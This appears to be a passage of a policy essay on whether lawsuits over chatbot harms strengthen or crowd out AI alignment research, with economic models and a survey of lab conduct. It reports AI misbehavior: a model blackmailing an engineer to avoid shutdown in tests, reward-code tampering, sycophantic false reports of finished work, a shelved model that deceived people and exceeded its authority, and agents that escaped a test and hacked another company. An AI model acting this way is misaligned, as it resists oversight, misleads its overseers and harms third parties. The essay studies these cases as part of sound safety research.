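When AI labs release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what risks they found. Plaintiffs can quote it, along with anything else the lab has published. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide before their son's death, relying on successive versions of OpenAI's published guidelines for the model's behavior. A lab that had kept its guidelines secret would have been harder to accuse, at least until discovery.

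The chatbot death suits have so far revealed little about safety testing that was not already public. The allegation that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's testing into a week had appeared in The Washington Post in July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued. None of these suits has reached trial, and discovery may produce test results or internal objections that nobody outside the company has seen.

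OpenAI has disclosed more about mental health since the suits began. Its October 2025 estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal intent helps plaintiffs argue that the company could foresee the danger. OpenAI may have decided that silence would look worse, or that it needed to show progress.

On Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a general measure of openness, however, AI developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of their criteria, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data, the subject of many copyright suits, and about the effects of their models after release. Fear of lawsuits could explain both, but so could competition. In spring 2025, before any family had sued OpenAI over a death, the company released GPT-4.1 without a system card,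 and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

Outsiders can watch whether a lab keeps publishing the research that plaintiffs would find most useful, though they can't count the studies it decides not to do. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The study couldn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, but the families now suing OpenAI allege the same kind of dependence. If OpenAI stopped publishing such studies but still published tests of new models, that would be a reason to suspect that the lawsuits were discouraging this research.

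## Should pressure over present harms help alignment research or crowd it out?

Pressure over present harms should help alignment research if a lab pays for the extra safety work with new money and changes how its models behave. If the lab has a fixed safety budget or mostly adds filters, the pressure will probably take effort away from alignment. Experiments from 2026 suggest that narrow fixes do little to change a model's behavior in other situations. Training that teaches a model why some actions are better than others affects its behavior in more situations, but a court would find it hard to order.

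### How the suits could help

Sycophancy is an alignment failure as well as a danger to vulnerable users. It often arises because training rewards answers that people like. It can lead a chatbot to agree with someone's delusion, and it might lead an agent that writes software on its own to report that the work is finished when it isn't. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Since an agent may work on one task for days, a lab that found out why the safeguards weaken would learn something useful about agents as well as chatbots.

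Lawsuits can also draw attention to risks that planners missed. Dean Ball's *For All Issues So Triable* (2025), written soon after the Raines sued OpenAI, points out that the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and two prominent California bills never mention sycophancy. Ball, a policy writer who has often criticized American tort law, adds that researchers have better methods for testing whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. He thinks the Raines' case raises some of the hardest questions in alignment, such as when an AI should refuse a user's request and who should make that decision.

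However, sycophancy was already known before the lawsuits. Researchers had published work on it by 2023, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o four months before the Raines sued. The suits added a financial cost to the fault. Learning from lawsuits also requires someone to get hurt first, which may be tolerable for faults that injure people one at a time but not for a fault that could cause a catastrophe.

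Liability might also strengthen safety staff inside a company. A team that wants to delay a launch usually has to weigh a risk nobody has seen against expected revenue. After a lawsuit, the team can point to a claim for damages, and the company's lawyers may take its side. But those lawyers want to reduce liability, which doesn't always reduce danger. Several Meta researchers say the company's lawyers edited and vetoed studies of harm to users. A lawsuit could therefore give more power to the legal department than to the safety team.

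### The debate over funding lawsuits

In 2023, people who feared that AI could cause human extinction debated whether they should pay for other people's lawsuits. Supporters argued that present harms, such as copied artwork, negligent products and pollution from data centers, are part of a larger danger, and that courts can rule on them now but can't rule on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. One organizer asked for $40,000 to spend six months coordinating cases, starting with those of artists and writers whose work had been used as training data. Supporters also distrusted rules based on predicted risks, because companies can help write those rules, whereas in court they can only try to win the case.

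One supporter compared this strategy to stopping a coal plant. An environmental group worried about carbon emissions would be foolish, the supporter argued, not to help neighbors who are suing because the plant will spoil their view, since a win might keep the plant from ever opening.

That comparison works only if the lawsuit stops the plant. A copyright ruling that deprived a lab of its training data might slow the lab down, but a suit over a chatbot usually aims to change the product, and the company can go on training more powerful models. Similarly, a critic in the same debate said of environmental suits that an AI system running on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one running on coal.

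Another early objection was that companies would define safety by the damages they might have to pay. A company that fears lawsuits will work on whatever could cost it the most in court, which today means suicide, delusion and harm to children. Hardly anyone can sue over an alignment failure that has not yet injured them.

The company also has reason to prefer filters. A separate program that detects talk of suicide and blocks the reply is quick to install and easy to show to a judge, and the company doesn't have to understand why the model gave the bad reply. The Raines asked for refusals of this kind. But a filter would not stop a model that had learned the wrong goal, because the model could pursue that goal without mentioning a forbidden subject.

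Other critics worried that a nuisance suit could convince sympathetic lab staff that safety advocates were acting in bad faith. Supporters replied that years of friendly relations had given the labs talent and credibility without slowing them down. The critics' concern is reasonable for weak cases that safety advocates fund, but much less so for suits like the Raines', which a bereaved family would have reason to bring whatever safety advocates thought.

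Some participants suggested a compromise in which donors would fund a few early cases to show other lawyers which claims can succeed, then leave the rest to firms that work for a share of the payout. Donors should choose claims whose remedies would also reduce larger risks, even if other claims would bring in more money. Others thought donors should pay for amicus briefs instead, because well-funded plaintiffs were already suing. Skeptics warned that even a promising case could cost millions of dollars and end in a quiet settlement.

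### When a reward for one task harms another

Economists have studied a general version of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) uses the example of paying teachers based on their students' test scores. This may make teachers work harder, but it also gives them a reason to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test doesn't measure.

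Suppose tests measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly, but nothing measures the teaching of higher-level thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for each extra unit of work on basic skills is then

bonus = *v*₁ − *k* × *v*₂

Here *v*₁ is the value of one more unit of work on basic skills, *v*₂ is the value of one more unit of work on higher-level thinking, and *k* is how much work on higher-level thinking the school loses for each extra unit of work on basic skills. If *v*₁ is 10, *v*₂ is 12 and *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is 4, below the 10 the extra work is worth by itself. If *k* is 1, the formula gives −2, and the school would do better to pay no bonus. But if the two kinds of teaching support each other, *k* is negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

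Lawsuits reward an AI company for reducing harms that can be shown in court, much as pay tied to test scores rewards teachers for teaching basic skills. Much of the disagreement about lawsuits is therefore about how much effort this work takes away from alignment research. Supporters think it takes little or even helps that research, while critics think it takes a lot.

The model also helps explain why home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder in a hurry may neglect details that the owner can't easily check. Commercial construction contracts often do include such terms, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers can better specify and monitor quality.

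This reasoning could justify lower damages for present harms from AI, but injured families would then bear losses that the company caused. Making alignment work easier to check would be fairer, for example by giving outside evaluators access to a lab's models and records. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A lab could give its alignment team a separate budget and computing power that managers dealing with lawsuits can't draw on. A promise to do so would need enforcement, and the states suing OpenAI accuse it of breaking a pledge about computing power for safety research.

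### Splitting 100 units of effort

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the budget. Suppose a lab has 100 units of safety effort, made up of staff time and computing power. It spends *h* units on visible harms and *a* units on alignment, and it wants to minimize

*A*/*h* + *B*/*a*

The first term is what the lab expects visible harms to cost it, and the second is what it expects alignment failures to cost it. Doubling the effort on either problem halves that problem's cost. At the best split, the last unit of effort saves the same amount in both places:

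*A*/*h*² = *B*/*a*², so *h*/*a* = √(*A*/*B*)

If *A* and *B* are equal, the lab splits its effort 50/50. If lawsuits quadruple *A*, the ratio of effort rises from 1 to 2, and the split becomes about 67/33. Alignment loses a third of its effort, although nobody at the lab has decided that alignment matters less.

This loss happens because the total is fixed. If the lab can instead buy more effort at a constant cost of *c* per unit, it will keep buying until the last unit saves exactly *c*:

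*h* = √(*A*/*c*) and *a* = √(*B*/*c*)

Quadrupling *A* then doubles *h* from 50 to 100. It leaves *a* at 50, because *A* doesn't appear in the second formula.

Work on visible harms may also help with alignment. Suppose a quarter of it does, perhaps because staff who fix sycophancy learn how training produced it. The total effort serving alignment is then *a* + *h*/4.

| Situation | Total effort | Visible harms (*h*) | Alignment (*a*) | Effort serving alignment (*a* + *h*/4) |
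|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the lawsuits** | 100 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| **Lawsuits quadruple *A*, fixed budget** | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
| **Lawsuits quadruple *A*, budget grows by a quarter** | 125 | 83.3 | 41.7 | 62.5 |
| **Lawsuits quadruple *A*, effort at constant cost** | 150 | 100 | 50 | 75 |

With this spillover, the lab needs a total of 125 units to leave alignment no worse off than before the lawsuits, rather than the 150 it would need without spillover. If the lab can buy as much effort as it wants at a constant cost, the lawsuits leave alignment better off.

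The figure of 125 assumes the lab ignores the spillover when it divides its effort. A lab that counted its sycophancy work toward alignment would have a reason to cut its dedicated alignment research. If it did, the spillover would help much less, and the budget would have to grow to about 146 units to keep alignment at its starting level.

The calculation treats all safety effort as interchangeable, but an expert in parental controls can't easily take over a project on detecting deception, or vice versa. Computing power is easier to move between projects. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so a lab may not be able to hire more of them at the same cost per person, even if it has the money.

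Lawsuits could also raise *B*, because executives who have seen sycophancy hurt people may take other alignment failures more seriously. If *B* doubled while *A* quadrupled, a lab with a fixed budget would put about 41% of its effort into alignment, a much smaller loss than if only *A* had quadrupled. The extra effort could also come from outside the safety budget, for example from staff who were building new features.

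The formula also leaves out what the lab does once its products seem safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Similarly, a lab that had reduced its legal risk might release more powerful models sooner. Alignment research could then fall behind those models even if it kept all its staff.

### Do narrow fixes carry over?

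The assumption that a quarter of the work on visible harms helps alignment is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the true share directly, but researchers can test whether training against one kind of bad behavior improves a model's behavior elsewhere.

The most useful results come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied fictional situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests.

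The rate was much lower, about 3%, when the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasoning, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. A court order that required a chatbot to pass a fixed list of suicide prompts could have the same effect.

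Training carried over better when the examples showed the model giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so that the AI itself had no chance to blackmail or sabotage anyone. This training matched the best result on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the broader audits. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate rose back to 19%.

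These results partly support the hope that chatbot suits will help alignment, because they show that training in ordinary conversations can improve how a model acts as an agent. But Anthropic had already trained its Claude 4 models to behave well in conversations, and Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved as agents largely because that training included so little work with tools. Training a model to respond better to distressed users might therefore improve its behavior elsewhere if it learns good judgment, but probably not if it only learns to recite a hotline number. The study didn't test training on conversations about suicide. It mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

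*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested sycophancy more directly. The researchers trained a model in a series of situations where it could earn rewards dishonestly, beginning with flattering users about their politics. In a later situation it had not trained on, the model rewrote the code that calculated its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. Training it to stop the earlier, milder behavior made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. This is evidence of some spillover, though the researchers had designed the series to encourage dishonesty, and the tampering was rare to begin with.

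Newer work suggests that AI could make known failures much cheaper to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to users who try to bypass safeguards. The best methods reduced the failure they targeted, and the improvement held up on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in larger models. These methods also beat those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

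If AI made each unit of work on visible harms four times as productive, that would offset the quadrupled pressure in the example above and return the lab to a 50/50 split. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, so the main results don't show that a fix for sycophancy also reduces deception. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive later training on other tasks.

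That kind of durability has varied between experiments. In Kutasov and colleagues' study, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behavior. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI with one trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and found no substantial difference between them in realistic conversations and agent tasks. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is hard to say which of these explains the disagreement.

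Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, is fairly pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His team now gives more attention to present-day safety problems, including why models misbehave. Research into visible failures can therefore be alignment research if it looks for their causes.

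Success with current models may also be weak evidence about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about later systems. If he is right, a lab could fix every fault today's plaintiffs complain about and still lack the methods it will need to align a much more capable model.

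### What would settle the question

The most informative figures would be the staff and computing power that each lab gives to work on visible harms and on alignment, before and after the lawsuits. If a lab doubled its work on visible harms without cutting alignment, its budget was probably flexible. If alignment shrank as the other work grew, and didn't shrink at similar labs that faced fewer suits, crowding out would be the more likely explanation. Job titles would not be enough, because a company can move someone from alignment to product safety without changing the name of the team.

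It would also help to know whether a lab had changed the model or only added a filter. Outside testers could find out by running the model with its filters turned off. If it still encouraged a suicidal user, the fix had protected users without making the model better aligned.

A lab could measure the spillover by training one copy of a model on good replies to distressed users and another on replies that also explained the reasons for them, while leaving a third unchanged. It would then test all three for deception, sabotage and blackmail in tasks unrelated to mental health. This need not take much computing, at least for a small model, since Chen and colleagues' agents trained theirs for about 30 minutes at a time on a single chip. If neither trained copy did better than the unchanged one, the case that pressure helps alignment research would have to rest on larger budgets or more influence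 for safety staff.

Records of delayed launches could show whether safety staff had gained that influence. A delay over a suicide risk might mean only that the lawyers feared another claim. If safety staff also began winning delays over problems nobody could yet sue about, that would be much better evidence that the lawsuits had helped alignment.

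## What have AI labs done with their safety effort under legal pressure?

OpenAI has done more work on mental health since families began suing it over deaths. The public evidence doesn't show whether its alignment research grew or shrank as a result. Its clearest known cut to alignment work came in May 2024, more than a year before the first of those suits, when it closed a team it had promised a fifth of its computing power. States suing OpenAI now cite that promise as evidence of deception, which may make other labs wary of making such specific promises.

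### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't see a lab's full safety budget, but they can see when it opens or closes a team, publishes research, adds a test to a system card, awards grants, promises computing power or delays a model. All of these signs can mislead. A lab can close a team and keep its members working on the same problems, and a paper may appear long after its authors have moved on. Counting papers or tests also treats them as equal, although one alignment experiment on a large model may use more computing power than a series of tests on how a chatbot answers distressed users.

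Labs also have reasons unrelated to lawsuits to underfund safety research. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the research has high upfront costs and that competitors benefit from the results without paying for them. Competition for market share also encourages labs to spend on products instead. If alignment research shrank at a lab facing lawsuits, the suits would be only one possible cause.

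### Published research before the suits

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measure of what labs were studying before they came under legal pressure. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It uses an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. The companies' safety research was mostly about alignment and pre-release testing. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

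They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with the risks of AI products in use, such as misinformation, medical settings, persuasion and copyright. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By this count, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers, about 4%, dealt with these risks, compared with 6% at the universities. Only six company papers covered behavioral topics such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, which are central to the current suits.

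Critics of harm lawsuits worry that work on present harms will displace work on alignment. Strauss and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry. They think commercial incentives and a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes have led companies to neglect the harm their products do now, and they recommend using lawsuits as a guide to what needs studying.

The 4% figure somewhat overstates the neglect, because it is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, and only 16% of those were about safety. The study's listed search terms do not include suicide, self-harm or loneliness, so it could have missed papers on those subjects. Research on the risks of deployed products is also hard to separate from alignment research. The study counted reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the signal used to train it, as a risk of deployed products, although it is a standard topic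 in alignment research.

The data end five months before the Raines sued OpenAI, so they can only serve as a baseline. Extending the count through 2026 would help, but a single lab publishes too few papers for the count to show whether its priorities changed in response to lawsuits. After the adjustment for shared authorship, OpenAI had 64 papers in just over five years, or about 12 a year, so three extra papers on mental health would look like a major change in priorities.

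### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It was led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the work 20% of its computing power over four years, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's safety team got only 1 to 2% of the company's computing power. It also misdates the company's pledge to the team to 2022. One researcher said that most of this computing power was on the company's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Florida took these claims from an April 2026 article in The New Yorker, so its lawyers still have to find records or witnesses to prove them. Jeremy Kahn had already reported in Fortune in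 May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

Even with the records, it may be hard to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge. Its announcement promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date," which is different from 20% of everything it would ever have. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and its total later grew to 1,000. The team could have received everything it was promised and still had only a small share:

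20 / 1,000 = 2%

If the total had grown only to 200 units, a 2% share would be 4 units, a fifth of what OpenAI had promised. The four years also don't end until July 2027.

The generous reading is not very convincing, though, because OpenAI closed the team after ten months. Sutskever and Leike left, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. In October 2024 it also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. No family had yet sued OpenAI over a death, so the death suits can't have caused either closure.

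### After the Raines sued

Much of the new safety work OpenAI announced in the months after August 2025 concerned its users' well-being. It changed how ChatGPT responds to distress and added emotional reliance to its standard tests. In October it set up a council of eight outside experts on well-being, and in December it offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health.

OpenAI also kept funding alignment research. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. That was nearly four times the mental health grants, but less than the $10 million it had announced for outside alignment research in December 2023. All these sums are tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue, and they fund work outside the company, so we can learn little from them about how OpenAI uses its own staff and computers.

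Some of the changes combined work on harms to users with work on catastrophic risks. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would run its program on catastrophic risks. Sam Altman's announcement mentioned models' effect on mental health as well as their growing ability to find security flaws. The new head might use what the company learns about one problem to solve the other, or might have less time for each.

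Staff also move between labs in ways that are hard to classify. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. She left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic's alignment team. Counting job titles would show one more alignment researcher at Anthropic and no fewer at OpenAI, even if she were studying much the same questions as before.

The legal pressure that dealt most directly with control of OpenAI came from state attorneys general rather than injury suits. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to block the company's restructuring if it met certain conditions. One was that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit chose Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report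 Card*, which is critical of the company, suspects a publicity move because OpenAI was under fire at the time over the Hugging Face hack. It also notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The attorneys general could ask for a new director because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure, which gave them leverage that an injured family doesn't have.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

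OpenAI promised to give alignment a fifth of its computing power. No law required it to do so, but consumer protection law, which forbids companies to mislead their customers, may apply to the promise. In Florida, a deceptive act is any "representation, omission, or practice" likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

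American regulators have applied this approach to online privacy since the 1990s. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of breaking its own privacy promises. No general federal law required the company to publish a privacy policy, but once it said how it would treat people's data, the FTC could hold it to that.

The computing pledge plays a smaller part in the state suits than the publicity suggests. Florida's list of the false statements it is suing over includes the claim that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, but not the pledge. The pledge appears in the background section, as evidence of how OpenAI treats safety. In the October suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix, the pledge is only one of several things that allegedly gave a false impression of safety.

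The states have good reason not to rely on the pledge alone. A broken promise is usually deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or later falsely implied that it was keeping it. The promise also has to matter to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot by how much computing power its maker gives to alignment research.

California has a more promising claim. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI over how the company tests AI agents. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. These assurances described what OpenAI was doing at the time, so its records should show whether they were true. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI's conduct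 broke the state's deceptive practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Florida's negligence claim depends less on OpenAI's statements, because the state argues that the company voluntarily took on a duty of care by selling ChatGPT there. If a court agreed, OpenAI would owe that duty whatever it had said about safety.

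A lab can avoid deception claims by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them, and making fewer is cheaper. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC. OpenAI could obey that part of an order by rewriting its advertisements. A lab that has watched these suits might also announce that it "intends to devote significant resources" to alignment, a statement nobody could enforce.

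Florida also uses OpenAI's own disclosures about risk against it. The state quotes a warning in the company's 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes, and treats the warning as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger. It also cites a study of loneliness among ChatGPT users that OpenAI published with the MIT Media Lab.

Labs also weaken their promises for reasons other than lawsuits. In April 2025, before the Raines sued, OpenAI revised its plan for handling severe risks and said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If labs' promises become vaguer, competition may be as much to blame as lawsuits. Laws that require labs to publish safety plans limit how much they can withhold, but a lab can still write a plan that commits it to little.

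### Why Anthropic is a poor comparison

Anthropic is the obvious lab to compare with OpenAI because it faces far fewer injury claims and publishes a lot of alignment research. It also has a suicide-risk detector, which shows that a lab can work on present harms without facing many wrongful-death suits.

However, the two companies differed long before the lawsuits. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Anthropic's adults-only rule should also reduce injuries to children. Safety effort may also affect lawsuits rather than the reverse, because a lab that takes more care before releasing a model may be sued less often.

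Anthropic has also faced pressure. Forty-four attorneys general warned it and other companies about harm to children (Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). In June 2026 the Trump administration told it, on national security grounds, to cut off foreign users' access to two of its models (Fortune (2026)). In November several nonprofits sued Anthropic along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

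Anthropic's lawyers can also learn from the suits against OpenAI. Suppose those suits led both companies to add the same amount of work on users in distress, OpenAI because families had sued it and Anthropic because it feared being sued next. A researcher comparing the two increases would find no difference and wrongly conclude that the suits had no effect.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. If the allegations about GPT-4o's rushed launch are true, OpenAI's safety staff had much less influence in 2024.

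This could be a sign that lawsuits have given safety staff more influence, since the families' suits are about chatbot conversations, not agents that exceed their authority. But OpenAI was under several kinds of pressure in 2026, and some were much more closely related to the model's faults than the families' suits were.

| Pressure in 2026 | Main concern | Match with the model's reported faults |
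|---|---|---|
| **Private injury suits** | Suicide, delusion and violence | Weak |
| **Florida's suit** | Harm to users and false claims of safety | Moderate |
| **The July security incident** | Agents that broke out of a test and hacked another company | Strong |
| **State investigations of that incident** | Whether OpenAI can test agents safely | Strong |
| **Plans to sell shares to the public** | Scandal, but also delayed products | Unclear |
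| **Warnings from current and former staff** | Losing control of AI | Strong |

After the July incident, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to it until the company could show it could run them responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had let the agent work without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Two months later, releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been hard to defend. Such a model would also have been a poor product, because businesses don't want agents that deceive them.

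The decision is therefore weak evidence about the injury suits. Suppose there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would shelve such a model if the suits had strengthened its safety staff, and a 60% chance if they hadn't, because the July incident might have been enough. Someone who began with no view either way should now put the chance that the suits had strengthened the staff at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

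OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay shows that alignment tests can stop a release, but not whether the company assigned more people or computing power to fixing what the tests found.

### The records that are missing

The public record shows a shift toward work on users' mental health at OpenAI, but no clear shift toward alignment or away from it. To detect such a shift, researchers would need consistently defined quarterly records of how each lab has divided its computing power since 2023. They would need totals as well as shares, because the two can move in opposite directions. If a lab's computing power for alignment tripled from 5 units to 15 while its total grew from 100 to 1,000, alignment's share would fall from 5% to 1.5%. The quality of the chips also matters, as does how often managers refused the alignment team's requests.

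The state suits might reveal some of these figures. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking its computing pledge, which gives them a reason to demand its allocation records in discovery. They may have to fight for those records. The California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI has so far answered the office's subpoenas about the agent incidents with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

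## Can a lawsuit address loss of control or catastrophe directly?

In the fall of 2026, ten states and four nonprofits asked courts to restrict how AI companies develop their most powerful models. None had won such an order by mid-November. Their best evidence is an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. A court can penalize a company for an incident like that, or order it to prevent the next one. Making a company pay for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet is much harder, and it would be impossible after a catastrophe that left nobody to bring a lawsuit.

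### Losses nobody can collect

The risk of human extinction does not increase the damages a company expects to pay, because no one would be left to claim them. The risk of an AI takeover does not increase them either, if the takeover would end the courts' power to enforce a judgment.

Damages also deter poorly when people survive but their losses exceed what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company spends *x* on safety, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that costs other people *H*. If the company has only *W* to pay with, it will choose the *x* that minimizes

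*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *W*)

Say a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the lab expects to pay only $1 billion because it can't pay more than it is worth. It would lose money by spending $3 billion to remove the risk. The threat of damages wouldn't persuade its executives to spend the money, though they might do so anyway, since they would have to live through the catastrophe too.

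Courts also usually wait for an injury. A judge can forbid a threatened harm, but the plaintiff has to show that the threat is real. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle the men to sue.

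In 1984, opponents of genetic engineering sued and blocked a University of California field test of modified bacteria because the federal agency that approved it had not done the environmental review the law required. The test went ahead in 1987. No federal law requires a similar review before a company trains an AI model, so plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe have to rely on older, more general laws.

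### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil (2024) wants companies to pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, and would start with strict liability. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts don't count not building the model as one. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably obedient, a lab could take every reasonable precaution, hurt people anyway and owe nothing. Under strict liability the lab would have to pay, so it would have to consider whether the model was worth building.

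American courts already apply strict liability to uncommon activities, such as blasting, that stay highly dangerous even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks courts could treat the training of unpredictable advanced models the same way, or a legislature could tell them to.

He would then use punitive damages to charge for losses that no one could ever collect. In the simplest case, the charge for one incident is

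*P* = *U* / *q*

Here *U* is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, and *q* is the chance of a smaller incident that leads to a successful suit. If a model creates an expected uncompensable loss of $500 million and has a one in ten chance of causing a smaller incident, the charge is

$500 million / 0.1 = $5 billion

The company would owe this on top of ordinary compensation. Before releasing the model, it would expect to pay $500 million on average, equal to the expected loss it was imposing on everyone else.

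Current law doesn't allow this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that no court has based them on a catastrophe that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller incident caused $20 million in losses, this ratio would limit the charge to about $180 million, less than 4% of what the formula requires. In 1993, however, the Court upheld a $10 million award against a company whose scheme had cost the victim only $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost far more. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to adopt his plan, but the constitutional limit applies to statutes too.

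A jury would also have to estimate *U*. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then makes *U* $80 billion, while a one-in-a-billion chance makes it $80 million. Jurors could not determine from existing data which estimate is closer to the truth.

Weil's third change would require labs to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A lab would have to convince an insurer to cover such a model before training or releasing it, which would help if the lab's executives underestimated the risk. But Shavell (2005) showed that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. And if insurers can't cover a catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned, requiring full cover would amount to a ban, and requiring less would leave the worst risks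 uninsured.

The United States requires nuclear plant operators to cover only part of the damage a serious accident could cause. They must buy private insurance and, if such an accident happens, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. The government relies mainly on licensing and inspection to keep reactors safe.

### Preventing the warning but not the catastrophe

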